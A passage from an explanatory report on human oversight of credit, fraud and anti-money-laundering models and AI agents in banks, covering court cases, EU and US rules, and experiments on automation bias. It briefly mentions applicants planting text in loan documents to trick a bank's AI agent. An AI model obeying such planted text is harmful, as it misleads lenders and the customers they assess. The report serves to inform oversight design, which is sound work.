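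Cockerill fined NatWest £264.8 million, starting from the £287.8 million paid into the accounts during the period of the offences. Cockerill cut this by 40% because the bank had failed to monitor the money rather than laundering it, then doubled the result to reflect the bank's culpability. Cockerill then added 15% for punishment and deterrence, and subtracted a third for the guilty plea.

### Honest customers who lose access to their money

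The fine was over 500 times the roughly £500,000 in fees that NatWest had earned from Fowler Oldfield. That difference gives a bank a strong reason to drop any customer who looks suspicious. In the earlier example, closing every flagged account would remove 800 launderers and 9,990 honest customers, or about 12 honest customers for each launderer. As with refused loans, the bank would seldom find out which closures were mistakes.

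Front-line staff often cannot correct such a mistake. Once a British bank has reported a suspicion, it may need official consent to make the payment, and an employee who tells the customer about the report may commit an offence. The customer may therefore never learn what they need to explain.

In 2006 and 2007, HSBC's private bank in London delayed several payments for a customer, Jayesh Shah, because it suspected that the money came from crime. The bank told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. Shah blamed the delays for losses of over $300 million, after the authorities in Zimbabwe took an interest in his affairs. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), the High Court ruled for the bank because its suspicion had been genuine. Staff, rather than a model, had raised the suspicion, but a bank would tell a customer flagged by software equally little.

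NatWest's experience is a good reason not to let a relationship manager clear a customer alone. But the manager may be the only employee who knows the harmless explanation for a customer's activity. A bank can use that knowledge safely if a separate investigator has to check it against documents. For instance, an investigator could have checked the explanation for Fowler Oldfield's banknotes against invoices from Scottish jewellers, and an honest dealer could have used such invoices to keep its account.

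## Who answers for an override under bank rules and the law

Most laws on lending decisions bind the lender, not the employee who accepts or overrides a recommendation. These laws affect employees mainly through the lender's procedures, which determine who must sign a form, whose decisions a manager tallies and who must explain a mistake. A law meant to encourage independent judgment can therefore make it safer for staff to follow the model. No experiment appears to have tested how the main European and American rules change what bank staff do, so one has to infer their effects from the incentives they create.

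### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

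These duties would mean little if a lender could escape them by having an employee sign off on the algorithm's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the Schufa case. A woman identified only as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit bureau Schufa gave the lender negative information about her. She asked Schufa to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the lending decisions.

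The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Both the credit bureau and the lender must therefore comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. If the Court had accepted Schufa's argument that it had not made the decision, OQ could not have got an explanation of the score from either company. Schufa would not have had to give one, and the lender did not know how Schufa had calculated the score.

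The ruling depended on how lenders respond to scores. The German court that referred the case said a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this description. The CJEU did not examine lending records itself or say how often a bank must depart from a score before the score no longer counts as the decision. It left the German court to settle whether national law authorised Schufa's scoring, which the German court had already said it seriously doubted.

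How free staff really are to depart from a score has therefore become a legal question. Suppose three banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low Schufa scores.

| Bank | What staff do | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because a low score ends the application | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | Read every file and find many good reasons to approve | 150 | 850 |
| C | Read every file but find few good reasons, because the score is accurate | 20 | 980 |

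The score plainly determines the outcome at Bank A, while Bank B has a good argument that its score does not. Bank C is harder to judge because its staff think for themselves but still refuse almost everyone with a low score. The more accurate a score is, the more often careful reviewers agree with it, and the harder it is to distinguish their work from rubber-stamping by statistics alone. Bank C would need other evidence that its staff make the decisions, such as what they checked and whether they could approve a loan without a manager's permission. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018 likewise call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

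For the German lenders with traffic-light systems, the CJEU ruling probably creates more legal risk for red lights, which meant refusal, than for yellow lights, which an analyst reviewed. This is an inference, because the court ruled only on a score from an outside agency, while those systems combined Schufa's score with the bank's own data.

Article 22 does not penalise employees for following a score or overriding it. It gives banks a reason to let staff override scores, but a bank worried about compliance could respond badly, for instance by expecting each analyst to approve a few low-scoring applicants every month. If analysts had no new information about those applicants, their overrides would probably worsen more decisions than they improved.

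A bank that relies on a contract or consent has to involve a person only when a customer contests the decision. That may direct staff to the right cases, since a customer who objects often brings a fact the model lacked, as the German applicant with the severance payment could have done. But it does not help customers who give up after the first refusal.

The GDPR treats fraud decisions slightly differently. Its introductory text mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions. That text only helps courts to interpret the regulation, so a bank that blocks payments automatically on this ground still needs a law that authorises the blocking and protects the customer.

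### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The GDPR restricts decisions made without people, and the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out what people overseeing a "high-risk" system should be able to do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, but not scoring companies for business loans. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

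Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can

- understand what it can and cannot do,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the bank using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

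Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm every match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently chose not to require case-by-case confirmation for credit.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which the date moved to 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports. Until December 2027, European bank customers must rely mainly on the GDPR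 and existing consumer and discrimination law.

Even then, an underwriter who reviews a consumer's credit score will have a legal claim to training and authority, but because of the fraud exception, a fraud analyst who reviews the same customer's blocked payment will have none under Article 14. The exception does not match the evidence on where people need help, since the merchant's fraud analysts described in the previous section also had trouble using scores. Lawmakers may have treated fraud differently because payments move quickly and explanations can help criminals.

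Article 14 should make overriding easier because it rules out systems that employees cannot contradict, but it does not protect an employee whose override turns out to be wrong. A bank could give its underwriters an override button, train them to use it and still pay them in a way that discourages them from using it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, warns in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a decision does not by itself produce better outcomes. The paper's list of common "flawed assumptions" includes the beliefs that reviewers have the authority to decide and the means to override. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with European bankers supports the warning, because the AI's bias affected participants' choices even though they had both the authority and the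 means.

### Why American examiners counted overrides

American bank supervisors have paid more attention to overrides themselves. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to sort overrides by type, measure how the resulting loans performed and set a maximum override rate. Examiners would judge whether a bank's practices were reasonable. The OCC used the same three types as the FDIC, but described intuitive overrides more bluntly as based on "gut feeling".

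The purpose of tracking overrides was to check the model and to check for discrimination. If underwriters keep departing from the model for the same reason, it may lack an important fact. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* reported the concern that frequent overriding could lead a bank to apply its criteria unevenly. It added that a bank could break fair-lending law before running the model, by helping one applicant but not another improve the information on the form.

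A bank's total override rate can hide uneven treatment. Suppose a bank caps overrides at 5%. Of 1,000 applicants who pass the cut-off, 800 are White and 200 are Black. Loan officers refuse 24 of the White applicants (3%) and 18 of the Black applicants (9%). The 42 overrides are 4.2% of the total, within the cap, even though officers refuse Black applicants three times as often. Examiners also need to compare override rates between groups, using applicants with similar files, because risks that the group rates don't show can explain part of such a gap, as the mortgage studies found.

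### Deposit Guaranty and the cost of wide discretion

In January 1997, four months before it published that guidance, the OCC began examining Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which operated in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. The bank used a scoring system for about two-thirds of its home improvement loan applications. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, filed in 1999 after a referral from the OCC, loan officers could freely refuse applicants who passed and approve those who failed.

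| Applicants, 1995–97 | Applications | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,513 | 493 | 8.9% |
| Black | 2,597 | 830 | 32.0% |

These figures include the third of applications that the bank did not score, and they are not adjusted for differences in risk. A more telling allegation covers only scored applications and allows for the other factors the bank used. The OCC concluded that, among these, Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused as similar White applicants. The Justice Department also alleged that officers applied their criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly, and that the bank did not monitor them adequately.

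The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* says that officers made high-side overrides more often, and low-side overrides less often, for Black applicants than for similar White ones. Neither document gives the number of overrides for each group, so outsiders cannot check how much each kind contributed. The bank denied discriminating and said that legitimate reasons explained the difference. The parties settled, so no court tested the claims.

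The bank paid $3 million into a compensation fund. The parties had estimated an average of $12,000 per refused application, which implies about 250 people. By then another bank, First American, had bought Deposit Guaranty and replaced its procedures. The settlement held First American to a system with several layers:

- a central unit made the decisions, and branch loan officers had no discretion over home improvement loans;
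- the bank limited the percentage of overrides, and only a few senior managers could make policy overrides;
- senior underwriters took a second look at every refusal;
- a committee reviewed decisions weekly for consistency, and the bank analysed its lending by race every month.

This left branch officers with no decision to make, so they could neither defer to the model nor override it. It probably prevented some good overrides as well as biased ones, because branch staff were the people most likely to have met the applicant. The second look at refusals is the more interesting measure because it covered people turned down by the model as well as those turned down by staff. Reviewers therefore had to question a refusal whether or not anyone had overridden the score.

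In a summary of its work from 1999, the Justice Department mentioned that it was also investigating another bank over the use of overrides similar to those at Deposit Guaranty.

### Earnest's unrecorded exceptions

In a more recent case, the Massachusetts Attorney General settled in July 2025 with Earnest, an online lender that mainly makes and refinances student loans, over allegations that included unrecorded staff overrides. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies.

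Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but in practice, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, underwriters could override both recommendations until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no settled way to record them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on weighing them. An underwriter might give a better rate to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even if the score indicated a higher one. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

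Under such a system, the underwriter could override a recommendation easily. A policy requiring senior approval should have made this harder, but only if someone enforced it. The case shows that a bank's written rules are weak evidence of what its staff do.

The Massachusetts Attorney General also alleged that Earnest built a later model at least partly to reproduce decisions from its student-loan refinancing business. If so, the model would have learned the underwriters' inconsistent judgments. Staff who followed it would have made no overrides, so a count of overrides would not have revealed the inconsistency. Removing people from the decisions would not have solved the problem either, because one of Earnest's models penalised applicants from colleges whose former students often defaulted, which allegedly hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more than White ones.

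Another allegation concerns how Earnest's staff explained refusals. American lenders must give a refused applicant specific reasons. Staff chose these from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the model's factors, and picked a substitute when the real reason was missing. Later, a program generated the reasons, but when it failed, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its result.

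*TechDispatch* calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The nearest employee absorbs the blame for a system they do not control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An Earnest employee who invented a plausible reason would have seemed to be doing the job, but the applicant would have received a false explanation and nobody would have learned why the model had refused the loan.

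Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. If it continues to let underwriters use their judgment, it must train them in fair-lending law, control their overrides, review their decisions every year and keep records of them for at least four years. Unlike First American, it does not have to take discretion away from its front-line staff.

Earnest must also record, for each application, the model's inputs and prediction, how staff or systems used the prediction, the final decision and any later default. This requirement may matter more than the controls on overrides, because it lets Earnest trace a bad loan to a recommendation that someone wrongly accepted as easily as to one that someone wrongly rejected. A bank that keeps a file only on overrides can trace bad loans only to wrongly rejected recommendations.

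### The guidance that no longer mentions overrides

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces the 2011 version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which introduces the same text, also withdraws the 1997 guidance that told banks to classify, cap and track overrides.

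The new text does not mention overrides. It suggests that banks understand a model's limits, compare its output with what later happens and arrange for "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine the model critically. Unlike an underwriter questioning one recommendation, these experts question the model as a whole. A bank could follow every suggestion without knowing how often its underwriters override a score.

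The guidance is also less forceful than its predecessors. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets.

It covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative AI (such as language models) or AI agents, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks' general duties still require them to manage the risks of these tools. In April the supervisors planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some suitable tools.

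Banks still have a practical reason to track overrides without the guidance, because fair-lending law still applies. The authorities in both enforcement cases complained of poor records, and a bank that keeps none will find it hard to notice biased overrides or defend sound ones. But a national bank's examiner can no longer cite this OCC guidance when asking for the figures.

Some other countries still have explicit rules. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to name the people who approve overrides and to track separately how those overrides perform. Its wording matches the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, and covers cases where staff "altered" a model's inputs as well as those where they rejected its output. A rule like that could have caught the loan officers at the European bank who kept adjusting an applicant's expenses until the rating passed.

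In *Input and Output Overrides*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires bank staff to document and justify each override and get it approved. A bank must recalibrate or replace a model that staff override often and by large amounts. The rule treats repeated disagreement as possible evidence against the model, not only against the staff. But it could lead a bank to change a good model that underwriters override because they earn a commission for making loans.

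### Which mistakes an employee has to explain

These rules share a requirement that staff justify and record their overrides. This is sensible, since a bank cannot learn from overrides it does not record, and the evidence from trade credit and small-business lending favours asking staff for the new fact behind each one. But asking for a reason only when staff disagree with the model makes agreeing safer for staff.

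Each row of the table describes a hypothetical case in which an employee makes a wrong decision at a bank that records overrides and tracks repayment. The table is an inference from the rules, not a finding.

| Model's recommendation | Employee's decision | What the bank later sees | Who probably has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | A default | The team responsible for the model |
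| Refuse | Approve (low-side override) | A default and a signed override | The employee |
| Approve | Refuse (high-side override) | An override, but no sign that it was wrong | The employee, if anyone asks |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing | Nobody |

An employee takes the most risk by approving someone the model would refuse, and the least by agreeing with a refusal. Tracking the performance of overrides, as the OCC used to ask banks to do and Bahrain still does, increases this difference, because the only overrides with a repayment record are low-side ones, where the employee approves a loan the model would refuse. At the Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers, these were also the cases where explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow seemed to add the most.

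Some experimental evidence fits this reasoning. Trade creditors departed further from the model once an override no longer contradicted the credit report on file, and loan officers in India lent more cautiously when defaults cost them money. Neither experiment tested a legal duty to document overrides, and the slider used by the trade creditors changed other things besides the paperwork.

Fair-lending checks have the opposite effect in the third row. If examiners compare refusals by race, an officer who turns down a Black applicant with a passing score may have to justify the refusal, even though no default will prove it wrong. First American's second review of every refusal also covered the fourth row. Without such checks, an employee who agrees with the model's wrong refusals may never hear about them.

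### Senior managers or a person in every decision

Britain puts more of the responsibility on senior managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Since 2024, the Bank of England has also expected a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk if the bank uses its own models to calculate its capital requirements.

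In May 2026, this approach became part of a wider argument about human oversight of AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop.

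The evidence on bank staff lends considerable support to that view. Reviewers cannot correct many of the faults in human review. An underwriter cannot change the bonus scheme, and NatWest's investigators could not fix the software that recorded cash as cheques. A senior manager could have done both, and personal liability gives senior managers a reason to find out about such faults.

Someone who sees the totals can also notice errors that can't be seen in any single file. Suppose a software fault halves the recorded income of 1,000 self-employed applicants, and 50 reviewers handle 1,000 files each. On average, each reviewer sees 20 of the faulty files over weeks of work, and each file looks like an ordinary application from someone with a low income. A manager who compares this month's refusals with last month's should see at once that refusals of self-employed applicants have risen. The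 bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was also visible only across many decisions.

One reason to review individual decisions is that totals hide some errors. A mistake about one applicant whose severance payment covers the months until his pension will not noticeably change any monthly figure, and the senior manager will never hear of him. Someone has to read his file or speak to him to catch it. The studies of trade creditors and of Chinese lenders suggest that staff help in such cases when they have facts the model lacks.

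*TechDispatch* describes the period before an output takes effect as the critical window, because a person can still prevent the harm. Fining a senior manager two years later does not return a stolen payment or the house a family lost to another buyer. Customers also have their own claim to a person's attention under Article 22, however the bank assigns responsibility internally.

These arguments support reviewing selected cases better than reviewing every case. A reviewer is most useful when a customer offers new information or when the harm would be hard to undo. For a routine small loan, where the reviewer sees only what the model has already used, the reviewer's signature does little more than identify someone to blame. Overall accountability can't replace review of the selected cases, but it is a better safeguard than sign-off on routine loans.

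Holding senior managers responsible also has a weakness. A manager whom regulators might accuse of failing to take reasonable steps will want controls that look good on paper. A tested model with a strict cap on overrides is easier to defend than the judgment of 200 underwriters, so the manager may make it even safer for staff to defer to the model. Alternatively, the manager may insist that an employee sign every decision, so that responsibility appears to lie with the employee. There is no direct evidence of how often British banks do either.

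A supervisor could reduce both temptations by requesting more than a report on overrides. It could also ask for a random sample of recommendations that staff accepted and that later proved wrong, and a fresh review of some refusals. The manager would then have to ask underwriters why they agreed with the model as well as why they overrode it.

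## Reviewing AI agents in banks

In most of the studies so far, staff compared a model's score or recommendation with a file that people had prepared. In 2026, some banks handed that preparation to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as reading an applicant's documents, working out their income and writing a summary. At the banks that have described their agents in most detail, a person still makes the decision but now starts from what the agent has written.

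### TD's mortgage memos and BMO's credit assessments

TD, one of Canada's largest banks, began using its first agent in January 2026. In its May announcement, TD (2026) described agents as completing tasks "with minimal human intervention". American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* and Banking Exchange give the steps:

1. The borrower supplies documents such as a purchase agreement, identification, account statements and proof of income.
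2. The agent sorts the documents and extracts the key facts, sometimes from blurry phone photos.
3. It calculates the borrower's income. Because language models can slip in arithmetic, TD's developers have it use a rules-based tool, such as a calculator.
4. It checks for the borrower's consent, compares the figures with selected bank policies and looks for discrepancies.
5. It writes a summary memo.
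6. A credit adjudicator, the employee who decides on the loan, reads the results and makes the decision.

TD says the agent does in under three minutes what used to take 15 hours on average. American Banker describes the 15 hours as the time a person needed to process an application, but PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* describes them as the time before an underwriter could open the file. The second description is more plausible, because TD's whole adjudication process cost only $281 a mortgage before the agent arrived (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026, *AI backlash hits banking*). That would pay for 15 hours of work only at under $19 an hour. Much of the 15 hours was probably waiting, so the agent likely saves far less than 15 hours of labour per application, and checking each memo thoroughly could use up much of that saving.

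In October, TD (2026) announced two more agentic tools for mortgage operations. The bank put the value of all its AI at 334 million Canadian dollars for the year to October (PYMNTS, *TD Bank Delivers $234 Million in AI Value During Fiscal 2026*, 2026), but that total does not measure whether mortgage decisions improved.

Underwriters at Bank of Montreal (BMO) used to write each credit assessment for company loans themselves, but some now use an assistant called Aura. According to BMO's *Aura* (2026), the assistant gathers information from approved internal systems and drafts commentary for the main sections of the assessment. The underwriter then checks and refines the draft, and remains responsible for the analysis and the decision. BMO has moved Aura from testing into selected parts of its commercial bank and wants to roughly halve underwriting time, including the time spent checking drafts,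 by its 2028 financial year.

Neither bank's account includes a figure for how often staff correct the AI's text or reach a decision it did not point to.

### How far other banks have gone

Marcus Chromik says in McKinsey's *The future is agentic* that agents at Deutsche Bank help draft analyses for credit officers. In *Banks are using AI to review loans*, accounting advisers told Lugo (2026) that banks were using AI for routine work on loan files but leaving people to decide how much to set aside for bad loans. JPMorgan expects its next agents to work for hours across several applications with limited human intervention, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset*.

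Some lending decisions are already automated, though not necessarily by AI agents. TD's *Our Strategy*, for example, mentions an automated machine-learning platform for credit decisions at the bank's car-finance business.

There is less public detail about fraud and money-laundering alerts. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, says agents can sort alerts, gather context, draft the investigator's narrative and pass on the cases that need human judgment. A bank that bought the technology might use only some of these abilities.

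Surveys suggest that banks have widely adopted AI agents, but vendors paid for these surveys. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. Of those surveyed, 41% said their banks used agentic AI, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The 41% figure does not distinguish between banks whose agents draft and those whose agents decide.

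### When the agent writes the file

Suppose the self-employed electrician from the earlier example applies for a mortgage. The bank requires $30,000 in savings. The electrician's statements show $45,000, but $20,000 of that is a loan from a cousin that arrived last week. The agent misses the note about the loan and writes in its memo that the electrician has $45,000 in savings and meets the requirement.

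An underwriter who reads only the memo has no reason to doubt it, because nothing in it shows that the agent left something out. If the memo had given the electrician's income as $9,000 a month on one page and $90,000 a year on another, the underwriter could have noticed the inconsistency. An underwriter with a credit score could at least compare it with the application, the credit report or an interview, but the memo has replaced the documents that would have contradicted it.

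The underwriter can open the original statements, but checking only a few facts offers little protection. If one of a memo's 40 facts is wrong, an underwriter who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Checking all 40 takes much of the time the agent was meant to save. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying.

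Some applicants will try to exploit this. Hall told American Banker that people could write something in a document to trick the agent. An underwriter who never opened the document would not see the trick, and even one who did might be unable to tell whether the document was real. In *'This is an arms race'*, an American Banker article about documents faked with AI, a banker pointed out that banks have no shared database for checking the account number on a utility bill.

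### Which human advantages survive

Careful reading is no longer much of an advantage, because a language model can search a 100-page document without getting tired.

In several of the lending studies, human changes were valuable because they drew on soft information. Such information also gives an underwriter something to compare with the memo, but only if the bank keeps sending people to meet borrowers. If underwriters only read memos, they lose this advantage, and an agent that telephones the customer may gain it.

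Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank in Connecticut argued in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people in risk and credit "still know more about what's actually going on". That may be true of staff who learned the work before agents took it over. Deloitte warns that the long-term effect on junior jobs, where future leaders learn to use judgment, is still unclear. Someone who has never compiled a mortgage file may not know where errors usually occur.

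Banks can still hold a person responsible, as BMO does with its underwriters, but this does not give that person any facts they lack. In research on AI-assisted hiring described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did. Similarly, the microloan evaluators who were told they had primary authority read more carefully but did not make measurably better decisions.

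### Why a better AI may get less attention

A reviewer may have all the evidence and still not look at it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this problem and tested its predictions on 181 professional recruiters, not bankers.

In the model, a candidate is good with probability *p*, and the AI gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1. A number *a* measures the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal is worthless, and as *a* grows it approaches certainty. After seeing the signal, the reviewer should put the chance that the candidate is good at

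*P* = *p·s*^(*a*−1) / [*p·s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

The reviewer can follow the AI or check the case, which always finds the right answer but reduces the reviewer's payoff by *C*. A correct decision is worth 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the AI is so likely to be right that the expected gain from checking is less than *C*. A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so the reviewer checks fewer cases.

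The table shows this calculation for 1,000 candidates, half of them good, assuming a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth.

| Share the AI alone gets right | Candidates left unchecked | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 200 | 10 |
| 85% | about 510 | 16 |
| 95% | about 840 | 9 |
| 99% | about 970 | 2 |

Moving from the 75% AI to the 85% one raises the number of errors from 10 to 16, because the reviewer stops checking about 310 candidates. With a good enough AI, mistakes become so rare that results improve again, although hardly anyone is checking by then. The reviewer's choice is sensible in this model, because the 310 checks saved are worth as much as 31 correct decisions and lead to only six more errors. A bank that pays for its reviewers' time might accept that trade, but a customer affected by one of those errors would not.

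The model assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right, but the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment made the algorithm's decisions worse by trusting their own reading of the application.

### What happened with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters through an online freelance platform to choose candidates for a software job based only on mathematical ability. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications were built from an international survey that had tested people's math skills. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

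Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They had 12 practice cases with feedback, then 32 cases without it. The results cover those 32 cases and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for groups with AI combine the estimated effect of each system with the average for the group without AI.

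| AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% version, though they did not clearly open more sections of it.

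The evidence that recruiters using the weaker AI also made better decisions is thin. The difference in the share of correct decisions is about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The difference is larger on the ten-point score, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence, but it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the weaker AI's benefit came from more experienced recruiters, who also gained less from the almost perfect AI because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

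Recruiters in the 85% group were right about 74% of the time, some 11 points less than if they had followed the AI every time. This does not quite fit the idea that inattentive people simply defer to the AI. They paid too little attention to improve on its recommendations and still overruled it too often. Overrides improve accuracy only when staff are sufficiently more likely to reverse wrong recommendations than correct ones, and staff who are only half paying attention do not meet that condition.

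The experiment gives banks a good reason to measure the reviewer and the AI together before upgrading an agent, but it does not justify buying a worse one. Even on the most favourable reading of the results, recruiters with the weaker AI were only as accurate as that AI alone, and they spent 50% more time than recruiters without AI.

### The same worry in banks

By 2026 bankers were describing how hard it is to keep people checking AI's work carefully. Hildebrand said AI output had become so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." Hall argued that people cannot stay alert for an error that turns up once in 10,000 or a million cases.

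Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives with 27%, according to American Banker. The survey measured what worries respondents, not how often reviewers miss errors. The top two answers are hard to separate. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer noted that staff with an incentive to work fast will probably defer to the AI. A target such as BMO's could easily create that incentive.

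### Errors that appear only across many files

An attentive reviewer can catch some errors in a single file. If an agent mistakes a fortnightly payslip of $2,000 for a monthly one, it will report an annual income of $24,000 instead of $52,000, and anyone who opens the payslip can see why. A bias in how the agent weighs thousands of applications is harder to detect from one file.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, asked several language models to recommend decisions on real American mortgage applications. They varied the applicant's stated race and credit score and kept everything else the same. Newer systems have long since overtaken their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the figures are no guide to today's agents, but the same method can still be used to test them.

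| GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations | Average credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants' approval rate below White applicants' | 8.5 points | 13.3 points |
| Extra interest for Black applicants | 0.35 points | 0.47 points |

On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval. On a $300,000 loan, the extra 0.35 percentage points of interest would cost about $1,050 in the first year.

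A person reviewing these recommendations would probably not have noticed the 8.5-point gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants. The recommendations matched real lenders' decisions in 92.3% of cases, and each refusal could seem reasonable for that applicant. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 Black and 50 White applicants with similar finances. If the model refuses five of the White applicants, a gap of that size means it refuses about nine of the Black applicants, and chance could also produce that difference.

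The researchers found the bias by giving the same model the same application twice and changing only the race. A bank can't run this test on an underwriter, who would remember the file, so in this respect it can audit an agent better than it can audit its staff.

No reviewer could have applied the remedy either. When Bowen and colleagues added an instruction to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the average gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. The researchers acknowledge that lenders would not normally give a model the applicant's race. But a mortgage file contains other clues to race, such as an address, and an instruction that works when race is stated may not work as well on those.

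### Reviewing a sample thoroughly

A bank could have staff rebuild a random sample of files from the original documents instead of glancing at every file. This gives reviewers time to find omissions and lets the bank estimate the agent's error rate. If they check 300 random files and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

Customers whose files are not sampled get no protection, however, and a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 files. The bank can add more of the types of file where mistakes do the most harm. Its checkers also need to look at different evidence, or they may simply agree with the original decision, as NatWest's did.

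Sampling suits supervisors who care more about overall accountability than about having a person involved in every decision. None of the lending experiments compared sampling with a quick review of every file.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests inserting errors into AI output, recording whether reviewers notice them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 files and a reviewer handles 20 files a day, the reviewer sees a real mistake about every 50 working days. If one file in every 50 contained a planted error, the reviewer would see one about twice a week.

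A bank can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 planted errors and, over the same period, 12 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 of them, and the reviewers missed about eight.

That condition is the main weakness, because a convincing omission is much harder to plant than a wrong digit. Reviewers may therefore become good at finding wrong digits. They may also start to reverse correct work because they expect a trap. The bank must also remove every planted error before it affects a customer. Planted errors are still only a proposal for bank agents, and Dell'Acqua's experiment supports them only indirectly. Recruiters who expected more mistakes spent longer looking, but the experiment is weak evidence that they decided better.

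### Giving the reviewer other information

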